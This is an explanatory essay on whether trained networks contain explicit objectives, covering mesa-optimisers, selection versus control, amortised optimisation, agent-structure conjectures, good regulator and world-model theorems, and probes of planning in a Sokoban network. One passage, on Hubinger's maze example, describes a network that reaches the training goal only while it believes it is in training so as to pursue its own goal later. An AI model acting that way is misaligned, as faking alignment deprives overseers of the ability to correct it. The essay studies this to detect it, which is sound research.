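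A high score can nevertheless imply something about the internals. In the example of the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, the score of 0.19 nats equals the information its direction carries about the location of the cheese. Something in the mouse must carry that information from its nose to its legs, although a reflex that turns it towards the smell would be enough. This inference doesn't hold in every environment. If the cheese were always on the right, a mouse that always turned right would score 0.69 nats without sensing anything.

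Dennett argued that behaving well in many different circumstances places severe requirements on a system's internal organisation. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train equally well if someone connected it to other equipment, so very little inside it is specifically about temperature. If we add a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition makes the internals more complicated and harder to use for anything other than heating a room. Eventually we would say that the system contains a representation of its surroundings, or at least that one is implicit in how it is organised.

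The phrase "implicit in" does not specify whether the system has an explicit objective. Dennett holds that a system can follow a rule of good reasoning without containing a statement of it, much as a bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. A simple reflex is unlikely to produce a high score across many varied environments, but a large collection of specialised mechanisms could.

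MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that examining a network's mechanism might work better than measuring its behaviour. If researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned, they might find out which variables it is directed towards, and that finding might hold up better in a new environment. They also suggest applying their measure with utility functions that take a network's internal activity as input, which would combine the two approaches.

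## What counts as an explicit objective inside a system?

Researchers who reverse-engineered a network's algorithm would still have to decide what in it, if anything, counted as an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans, strategies or policies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A planning program is an optimiser because it generates plans and scores them. Gradient descent is also one, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. A network that classifies images is generally not an optimiser, even though gradient descent has adjusted it to make few errors.

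A trained network that fits the definition is called a mesa-optimiser, and the procedure that trained it is the base optimiser. *Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, since the network is one level below the procedure that optimises it. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term to a whole network whose learned algorithm is a search, not to a smaller agent inside the network. They mention TreeQN, a reinforcement learning system whose designers built a tree search into its network, and suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm by itself.

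### Three route-finders

Suppose the drive from A to D takes 4 minutes through B and 6 minutes through C. Three programs all choose the route through B.

- The *searcher* stores a map with driving times and an objective, which is to keep the total time as low as possible. It lists both routes, scores them at 4 and 6, and takes the lower.
- The *table* lists the next move towards D from each junction. An engineer compiled it by running the searcher from every junction and writing down what it did. The entry for A is "go to B".
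- The *rule-follower* always takes the leftmost road ahead. At A this happens to be the road to B, and at B it is the road to D.

Now B introduces a toll, which the driver minds as much as 5 extra minutes. An engineer edits the objective to add 5 to any route through B, and changes nothing else. The route through B now scores 4 + 5 = 9 and the one through C still scores 6, so the searcher goes through C. The table and the rule-follower still go through B. To redirect them, the engineer would have to rewrite the table or the rule, or compile a new table from the edited searcher.

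Suppose the engineer had also saved a copy of the objective in the table's file, as a note on how the table was made. Editing that copy would not change any journey, so a representation of an outcome inside a system is not always an explicit objective. A component is an explicit objective if it represents the outcome to be achieved, the system uses it to choose its actions, and changing it redirects the system's behaviour towards the new outcome.

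An engineer can also redirect the table by changing the entry for A to "go to C". But that entry represents a move, not an outcome, and changing it affects only journeys that pass through A. On a map with 100 junctions, one edit to the searcher's objective would reroute every journey on which the toll made another road cheaper. To get the same result from the table, the engineer would have to find and change every affected entry. This is Flint's idea of retargetability, applied to one part of a system.

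### What favours search in training

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition refers to a system's internals. A network that searches and a network that uses many heuristics may behave identically on every training example. Which one emerges then depends on other tendencies of the training process, such as a bias towards simple networks. Those tendencies act on the internals, so nobody can estimate how likely training is to produce an optimiser without some idea of what one looks like inside.

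Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be more useful when a system has to deal with many different situations. In their simplified model, training can supply P bits of optimisation power, in roughly Yudkowsky's sense, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. It divides the rest among the N kinds, so each one gets

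(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x.

For example, suppose that P is 100 and that a search contributing 5 bits costs 25 bits to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits for each without search | Bits for each with search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.75 |

With these numbers, search is worth building once there are more than five kinds of situation. If the system faces only a single situation, it is better to work out the answer during training.

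Search can also be a compact way of producing complicated behaviour. A general method for finding paths can be shorter to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favoured short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on just one maze could learn to solve all mazes. Tasks that involve predicting people might favour search too, because people often act as optimisers, and a network that can model their planning might reuse the same mechanism to do its own planning.

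Other features of training make search more or less likely. Gradient descent may fail to find a search algorithm, because it moves by small improvements and a search may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. Search is more likely in larger networks, which can represent more algorithms, and in networks with memory, which can spread a long calculation over several steps. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, because heuristics worked out during training are quicker to use. If the designers supply a search, the network is less likely to learn one. A model that only learns a separate output for every input cannot be a mesa-optimiser, because it does no search.

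These were theoretical arguments, and Hubinger and colleagues did not test them. They described the conditions as very poorly understood, and thought an experiment on the systems of 2019 would need an artificial set-up designed to produce a mesa-optimiser. (Researchers have since looked for search inside trained networks.)

### Selection and control

A definition based on search leaves out systems that steer towards a target without comparing options. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) proposed dividing optimisation into two kinds. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best it has found, so trying a bad option only wastes time. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile cannot fly several paths and keep the best, so it uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies, and each correction affects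 where it can go next.

Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimisation. Demski thought that things begin to resemble agents well before they search, though he did not call the narrower definition a mistake. A bottle cap has no sensors and does not respond to events. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, with so many sensors and responses that no single place in it represents a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going and steer by a formula, though Demski was unsure how real missiles work. Such a missile would have no objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it calculates how to reach a target represented in its own model. A chess program combines selection and control, since it has one attempt at each game but chooses every move by selection.

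The criterion from the route-finders gives different results because it does not require search. A thermostat's dial represents a temperature, the thermostat compares the room's temperature with it, and turning the dial changes how warm the room gets. The thermostat therefore has a very simple explicit objective, so a system can have one even if it can do almost nothing. The missile also has one if it stores its target, and the plant probably has none.

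The distinction also affects how one measures success. In a selection process, an observer can examine the options and their scores. With a controller, the observer has to imagine the paths the controller did not take, and may have to guess what it was steering towards. A system that plans with a world model needs both kinds of measurement, because it may choose the best route on an out-of-date map and then drive into a closed road.

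Demski tried several ways to make the distinction exact but was not satisfied with any of them. One was that every attempt counts in control, whereas only the final result counts in selection. This correctly classifies a gambler at a row of unfamiliar slot machines as a controller, because each pull wins or loses money as well as giving information. But it does not fit natural selection, which Demski regarded as an obvious case of selection even though it does not work towards one final result. Demski also considered whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

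### Doing the work in advance

The searcher and the table differ in when the optimisation takes place. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) calls a system a direct optimiser if it works out an answer when it meets the problem. An amortised optimiser has learned, from many problems and their solutions, a function that maps a problem directly to an answer. "Amortised" means that the work done in advance is spread over many uses. If the searcher needs 10 seconds to plan each journey and compiling the table takes an hour, the table saves time overall after 360 journeys.

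In situation s, a direct optimiser finds the action a that maximises an objective U(a, s). An amortised optimiser only evaluates a function f(s), which an earlier process adjusted until its outputs were close to good solutions. U may have been used to produce or grade those solutions, but evaluating f(s) need not involve U.

Unlike the route table, a neural network can give sensible answers in situations that were not among its examples. It may do this by extending the pattern of its earlier answers, without checking the new one against an objective. Millidge describes much of reinforcement learning this way. When training adjusts a policy directly, with no planning, the resulting system repeats and generalises behaviour that earned reward in the past, rather than trying to maximise reward in the new situation.

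Millidge expected amortised systems to be much safer overall. A direct optimiser with enough computing time can behave entirely unlike it did before, whereas an amortised one is limited by how well its learned function generalises. This is a reason to expect fewer surprises near the training data, but it leaves open how far networks can generalise and in which direction.

Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search to improve on those guesses. Editing the objective of such a system would only partly change its behavior. If an engineer reversed the rule for who wins but left the networks alone, the search would use the new rule wherever it reached the end of the game, and estimates learned under the old rule everywhere else. People also combine the methods, relying mostly on habit when a task is familiar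 or they are distracted, and planning when a task is new and they have energy to spare.

Amortised training can also produce a direct optimiser, if the best way to give the right answers is to solve each problem as it arises. Hubinger and colleagues call this a mesa-optimiser. In 2022 Millidge thought a powerful one would be hard to fit into a single pass through a typical network, which has a fixed number of steps and no loops. One reader objected that this was too confident, because nobody knows what kind of network direct optimisation needs.

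### Objectives that depend on context

A system may have several objectives, each of which affects its choices only in certain circumstances. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes human values in this way. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, where Turner worked, past rewards form "shards", which influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. For example, when a man tells a joke and sees his friend smile, his brain registers this as rewarding and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After enough of these events, he has a shard that favours friendship and becomes active in relevant situations.

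Some shards might be no more than habits, while others might represent an outcome and guide plans for reaching it. A route-finder could have two shards of the second kind, one that minimises time on weekdays and one that maximises scenery at weekends. Both objectives meet the criterion, but editing the one about time would change only the weekday routes. An observer could combine them into a single utility function that takes the day as an input, and Shah's construction shows that some such function always exists. The single function would be a better description if the route-finder also made trade-offs between the two objectives, for instance by accepting a slower drive on Friday to start Saturday near the mountains. If it never makes such trade-offs, it has two objectives and nothing that weighs one against the other.

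The theory is hard to apply to neural networks because it has no precise definition of a shard. Readers asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether that number changes over time, and one said that answering would probably require a mathematical description.

### Objectives held in text

An objective can also be part of a system's input. A commenter on Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) gave the example of decision transformers. These start from a model that predicts what happens in recordings of games, including the players' moves. If one specifies that the player eventually wins and asks for the next move, the model produces the kind of move a winner would make. Specifying a different result produces different play. The specified result therefore meets the criterion, although the system has no utility function, does no search and may be unable to estimate its chance of winning. It also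 does not reliably choose the move most likely to win, since it would probably copy a flashy but useless move if good players often made it.

A larger version of the route table, with entries for every destination, would behave similarly, going to C if the requested destination changed from D to C. It would have an explicit objective about where to go but none about time or tolls, so we need to ask both whether a system has an explicit objective and what that objective covers.

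A language model's objective may be in the prompt, and its search may be in the text it writes. If a user asks for the best route and says the toll counts as 5 minutes, the model might write down both routes, calculate totals of 9 and 6, and choose C. Millidge saw such written reasoning as a basic form of planning, and noted that a scratch-pad can carry information from one pass through the network to later ones, so an optimiser could form across many passes even if none fits into a single pass.

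The written plan is part of the optimiser only if the model uses it. An experimenter could change the total for C in the text from 6 to 10 and see whether the model now chooses B. If it still chooses C, something else determined its choice, and the plan resembles the unused objective in the table's file.

A prompt is inside the system if the system is defined as the model together with its instructions and notes, but outside it if the system is only the weights. The wider definition is convenient because anyone can read and edit the text. But the weights still determine how the model interprets instructions and whether it follows them. They may contain a further objective, such as carrying out instructions or gaining approval, or only a habit of following prompts, and deleting the prompt would not remove either.

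### Do human goals fit the definition?

Ngo had two doubts about Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also puts gradient descent, which only makes local improvements to its current solution, in the same class as people who plan. Ngo proposed describing goal-directedness by six traits:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
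- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally united in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and a system can have some without others. A calculator probably has none. Ngo considers a satellite navigation program consequentialist to a limited extent, because it takes congestion into account. A system trained on descriptions of the world might know a lot about it without representing itself as part of it. By this standard the searcher is only slightly goal-directed, although it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition perfectly. The traits describe the difference between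 people and route-finders much better than that definition does, but they are harder to look for in a network.

In 2026 Ngo went further and questioned whether goals are scores. *On Goal-Models* proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the system wants the world to be. A utility function can score any possible world, usually on a few simple features. But an architect with a detailed vision of a cathedral may be unable to say how far another design falls short of it, or whether a 30% chance of one building is better than a 60% chance of another. The architect can still work towards the vision, much as a missile keeps correcting its course. Someone far from their goal, such as a student who hopes to run a large company, first has to choose between plans, which is closer to selection. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because it is unclear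 what a world model is.

If this is right, it counts against requiring an objective function, but not against the criterion from the route-finders. The architect's vision meets that criterion because it represents an outcome and guides the work, and a different vision would lead to a different cathedral. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

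Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal has to be represented at all. They cite a 2024 study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity that tracks an animal's progress through a task. They take this to mean that the mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, because they represent their progress through a structure that can lead to several outcomes. A researcher who looked only for a representation of the final reward might miss the activity that tracks progress. But the mice might represent the reward too, since tracking progress doesn't rule that out.

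### Goal or belief?

The searcher also changes its route if the engineer edits its map. Suppose roadworks add 5 minutes at B, and the engineer enters the new driving time. The route through B then scores 9, as it did with the toll, so the searcher goes through C. The driving time is a belief about the road and the toll is part of the objective, but both edits have the same effect on the route. Someone who changed a number inside an unfamiliar network and saw it choose another route could not tell from the new route whether they had changed a belief or the objective.

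An observer might be able to tell the two edits apart by looking at what else the number affects. If the searcher can predict arrival times, it will predict 9 minutes for the route through B after the edit to the map, but 4 minutes after the edit to the objective. If it learns from experience, it will correct the time on the map after a 4-minute drive through B, but it won't change the toll. A system that neither makes predictions nor learns would give an observer less evidence. If Ngo is right that goals and beliefs are the same type of thing, they may also look alike inside a network and differ only in how the network uses them.

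Hubinger and colleagues worry about networks that represent the base objective without adopting it. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger gives a variant of the maze with red doors, in which a green arrow marks the end of every training maze and the network learns to seek the arrow. Suppose the network also understands that it is in training, and that training will alter it if it fails to reach the end. It then has a reason to go to the end for now, even in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, so that it can pursue green arrows later.

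Inside this network, a researcher might find a component that represents reaching the end of the maze. The network uses it to choose where to go, and editing it would redirect the network's behaviour. The component passes all three parts of the criterion, even though the network goes to the end only as a means of reaching arrows later. To test whether the end is only a means, the researcher could change the network's belief that it is still in training and leave the component alone. This network would then go to the arrow, while one that sought the end for its own sake would still go to the end. The test works only if the researcher can change the belief without changing the objective, which may be impossible if the network does not store them separately.

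## Does goal-seeking behaviour require goal-seeking machinery?

If sufficiently good behaviour guaranteed that a network contained an objective, nobody would need to look inside the network for one. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. One possible definition of such an architecture was a system that has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the claim both true and useful. For example, defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim true by definition, and therefore empty.

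*Agent structure problem*, a summary by Alex Altair's research group Dovetail, states as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. The "probably" is necessary because, as the group's page *Behavior versus structure* points out, infinitely many programs compute any computable function, so behaviour alone never singles out one of them. A theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as a limit on the program's size or a claim about which programs are likely to arise.

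### A table with a row for everything

A lookup table can produce goal-seeking behaviour without goal-seeking machinery. A complete table for tic-tac-toe is small, but tables grow very quickly as the task gets longer. If a system receives one binary observation at each step, the table needs a row for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible histories after 100 steps. A computer that filled in a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

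The philosopher Ned Block described a conversational version in 1981. His machine stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, and that any intelligence the machine showed belonged to the programmers who chose its conversations.

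Garrabrant similarly replies that the lookup table is not directly a counterexample, because using an agent-like architecture may be the only way to fill in a good one. The engineer who compiled a route table by running the searcher from every junction did this on a small scale. If each row can hold either of two actions, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the rows for the hundredth step alone, so nobody will find a good table by luck. A trivial program could print every possible table, but then someone would have to pick out a good one. Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

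Counting a search in the process that produced a system makes the conjecture easier to defend but less useful. One commenter brought up the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp itself doesn't seem to search for anything, but natural selection did, in a loose sense, and the world its ancestors lived in could stand in for a world model. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, but thought that evolution might not get far beyond the wasp without producing organisms that do their own searching. For a trained network, the broad version is true almost automatically, since gradient descent is a search. People who worry about what the network will do after training need the narrow version, which says the goal-seeking machinery is in the network itself.

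### Wentworth's version

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, set out a narrow version of this question. Wentworth wanted to prove that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very likely contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system became larger or more powerful. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a precise statement of the theorem with a proof.

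Wentworth used "search" to mean a component that accepts any of a fairly broad range of problems and returns a solution, not a procedure that lists and scores every action. The world model, a separate component, takes in observations and answers the search's queries. Both have to be modular. Apart from random noise, the search should receive only the problem from the rest of the system and send back only the plan.

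A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts "gets no credit". A proof for environments without hidden information also gets none, because everyday life is full of hidden information. A disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, since it must show that the claim fails in every realistic framework.

In the comments, Alex Flint raised some difficult cases, including a virus that can steer a whole population towards coughing without planning anything, and a short script that can take over computers across the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw in Linux. Another commenter replied that neither is robust, because people develop immunity or vaccines and programmers patch the flaw, whereas a system with a world model and a search process could look for another flaw. That seems right, but it makes the answer depend heavily on how many kinds of resistance "robustly" covers.

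Flint's other objection was to modularity. A system might begin with a rough plan and repeat three steps:

1. Draw several world models at random.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, giving more weight to the models with better scores.

After enough rounds, the plan should match that of an agent which first settles on its beliefs and then plans. But this system never stores its overall beliefs, and someone with only its machine code might be unable to separate the modelling from the planning. Flint conceded that the system would generally need more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate. The structure would then follow from competence and limited computation together, which is more plausible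 than its following from competence alone.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest theorem in this area comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two have the same structure. Harwood (2024), in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, complains that the paper makes misleading claims and doesn't clearly state what it shows.

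A regulator that controls a room's temperature illustrates the theorem. The weather is cold or hot with equal probability, and the regulator can see the weather and either heats or cools the room. Heating on a cold day or cooling on a hot day makes the room comfortable. Cooling on a cold day makes it freezing, and heating on a hot day makes it stifling. In the theorem, a regulator succeeds if it makes the result as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. A regulator that always chooses correctly gets a comfortable room every day, with an entropy of 0 bits. One that tosses a coin gets a comfortable room half the time, a freezing room a quarter of the time and a stifling room a quarter of the time, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. According to the theorem, a regulator with the lowest possible entropy and no unnecessary randomness takes one fixed action for each kind of weather.

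Conant and Ashby called this fixed correspondence between weather and action a model. But if the house were so well insulated that the weather made no difference, a regulator that always heated would also count as having one. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such a permissive definition of "internal model" covers systems that use no model, so the theorem is no evidence that good regulators need one. Ordinary thermostats also don't fit the theorem's set-up, because they react to the result, which is the temperature of the room, while the theorem's regulator receives no information about the result.

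Wentworth extended the theorem to regulators that receive only a clue about the weather, such as a barometer reading, and that maximise expected utility. The best regulator without unnecessary randomness responds the same way to any two clues that imply the same probabilities for the weather. For example, if a falling barometer and a north wind each mean an 80% chance of cold, it does the same thing after either one. It therefore behaves the same as a regulator that calculates the probabilities and discards the clue.

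Wentworth was unsure whether the same held for minimising entropy. A regulator can maximise utility separately for each clue, but the predictability of the result depends on what it does after all of them. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that it does hold, even if chance also affects the result. Suppose that after some clue the regulator heats with probability q and otherwise cools. Let A be the overall distribution of results if it always heated after that clue, and B the distribution if it always cooled, with the rest of its policy unchanged. The actual distribution is qA + (1 − q)B. Mixing distributions never reduces entropy below the average of the parts, so

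H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ q·H(A) + (1 − q)·H(B).

At least one of H(A) and H(B) is no greater than that average. The regulator therefore does no worse by making a fixed choice, and does better if A and B differ.

As Harwood notes, all of these versions concern only behaviour. A table with one row per clue satisfies them as well as a machine that works out the probabilities. Wentworth's more ambitious result, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), gives a condition under which the best minimal regulator must build an internal model. The condition is an information bottleneck. Roughly, the regulator must compress its observations into a memory before it learns its task, so the memory must keep whatever any of the tasks might require. The result constrains what the memory holds, but not how the regulator chooses its actions.

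Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the 1970 theorem does not extend far beyond its original set-up. Their own theorem is about what an observer can attribute to a system that performs a regulation task, so it belongs with Dennett's intentional stance more than with claims about machinery.

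### Reading a world model out of choices

A stronger result came from Google DeepMind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is competent at enough goals has learned the probabilities that govern its environment, and that an observer can recover them from its choices. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in.
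- The agent receives a goal as an input and responds to it without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The observer's estimate of p is then wrong by at most

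√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals. If it achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the estimate of p is off by at most 0.075. If it achieves only 50%, the error is at most 0.1. With 1,001 sub-goals and 90% of the best possible rate, the error is at most 0.024. Relative to p, the guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.001, the guarantee allows an error of almost 0.005 for the first agent, nearly five times p, so a competent agent may contain very little information about rare events.

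In the proof, the observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.7 on each push and then swings shut. The observer asks the robot either to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. The robot can influence the door only by pushing it, so its only useful decision is which button to press, and its choice shows which result it would rather bet on.

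| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

As k rises, the best possible robot switches from blue to red at 7, so the estimate is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet if its chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. More pushes make the estimate more precise. The observer can repeat the procedure for every action and every pair of states to build a complete simulator of the environment without looking inside the robot.

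Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' experience increased from 500 to 10,000 steps. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's third assumption. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with a learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model but doesn't show whether agents built without one acquire it.

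### Why looking one step ahead is different

The theorem gives no useful result for an agent whose goals all concern the next state, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could give one. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach a desired state. If one button opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, it presses the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2. Offering it two goals at once doesn't help, because "reach state 1 or state 2 next" is just a next-state goal that more states satisfy. The comparison between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven" requires repeated attempts.

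In the extreme case, all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal for every one-step goal, so the agent can perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. It could follow a fixed list of responses, as the Sphex wasp does.

### Changes in the environment and uncertain agents

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns agents that adapt to changed conditions instead of new goals. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that an agent that adapts to a sufficiently large set of changes must have learned a causal model, a model of which variables influence which. This requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals under fixed conditions. Suppose a barometer always falls when a storm is near. An agent that knows only that the two go together can plan well for various goals in that world. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, that agent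 will prepare for a storm, whereas one that knows the direction of influence won't.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions about new goals. The agent may now choose at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two buttons by coin toss every time and still meet the standard, so the observer would learn nothing about the door from its choices.

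The agent may also have poor information about which state it is in. Surprisingly, the theorem covers even an environment in which every state looks the same, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door often enough, so its only decision is still which bet to take, and it can win without ever finding out. The goals also refer to real states that the agent can't see. Cifuentes points out that if they referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

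Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.2, and the observer offers the agent a choice between one opening and a run of k failures. A run of seven has probability 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, so the best agent prefers it to the opening. A run of eight has probability 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, so the agent prefers the opening. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

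### No objective at the end of the proof

These theorems show that a competent agent must have a world model or behave as if it had one. None of them, including Cifuentes's 2026 extension, shows that the agent must represent a utility function or carry out a search. Richens and colleagues state that their proof establishes that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

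The reason is how they set up the problem. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the new theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. The observer supplies the goal, so the theorem can't be used to discover it. An agent that accepts instructions has an explicit objective in its input, as does the route table with an entry for every destination. The theorem assumes this objective and leaves open whether the agent has any others.

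The theorems do not rule out the lookup table either. They apply to any policy that is good enough, and a sufficiently large table can be such a policy. The table would need a row for every combination of goal and history. An observer who offered it the bets about the door would recover the right probabilities from its answers. In this sense the table contains a world model, although nothing in it predicts the effect of an action. Wentworth would not count the result as a solution to his problem, because it concerns only behaviour.

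### Altair's attempt

In early 2024 Altair led a team of six that tried to prove something about structure directly, working a few hours a week at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They imagined running every policy in every environment in a large class and discarding the policies that performed badly. To get rid of lookup tables, they would also discard any policy whose description was too long. They wanted to know how agent-like the remaining policies would have to be.

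Write t for the running time, δ for the shortfall from ideal performance, and n for the maximum length of the description. The team wanted a measure of agent structure that runs from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent, and a proof that every remaining policy scores at least

1 − ε(t, δ, n),

where ε shrinks towards zero as the policies run for longer and the permitted shortfall gets smaller. Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the minimum amount of agent structure inside it.

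The environments have to be varied enough. If they were all mazes without loops, an extremely short policy of keeping to the left-hand wall would always get out. The limit on policy length is also hard to set. If it is too low, it excludes every competent policy, so it has to leave room for at least one real agent, which requires knowing how long an agent's description is. A limit that excludes one giant table may still admit a large collection of small specialised rules, which is roughly how a 2026 essay listed in LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* describes language models.

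The team did not reach a theorem, or even a conjecture, because they never defined most of the quantities in the formula, most importantly the measure of agent structure. Altair acknowledged that a whole class of policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure. The group's later work, including theorems by Harwood and Cifuentes, is exact, but it concerns regulators and world models and doesn't define a measure of agent structure.

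Dovetail would welcome either answer. If the conjecture is mostly true, a network's performance would put a lower bound on how agentic it is. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents inside, and the group argues that these would be less dangerous and that people could build them with more confidence. This argument assumes that the danger comes from structure rather than performance. A system that reliably brought about a harmful outcome in all those environments would be dangerous there whatever its structure.

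## Have goals and planning been found inside trained neural networks?

The theorems don't settle whether any particular network contains a plan or a goal, so researchers have looked inside some. They began mainly with networks that play games, where a person can say in advance what a plan would look like, and have since moved on to language models. A network may contain a world model, a plan, a represented goal or a search that uses the goal, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

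### Probes and interventions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them on. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from these activations. If a probe can be used to predict a chess network's move two turns later from its current activations, those activations carry information about that move.

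However, the network may not use the information that a probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs the even numbers in order. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although counting in twos requires no planning. A flexible probe may also compute the answer itself, so researchers often compare it with a probe given only the network's raw input.

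Interventions test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, which a probe alone cannot establish. Researchers change activations while the network is running and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They can set activations to zero, add a pattern that represents a concept, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If replacing the pattern for "turn right" with the one for "turn left" makes a robot turn left, the pattern affects what the robot does. Interventions can also test for an explicit objective, since the criterion for one requires that changing the objective redirects the system.

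### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 researchers introduced a type of network that repeats its calculation several times before each move. They trained it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure, yet it behaved like a planner. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time to calculate.

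Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside such a network. They trained probes on its internal activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before starting, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was improving its plan.

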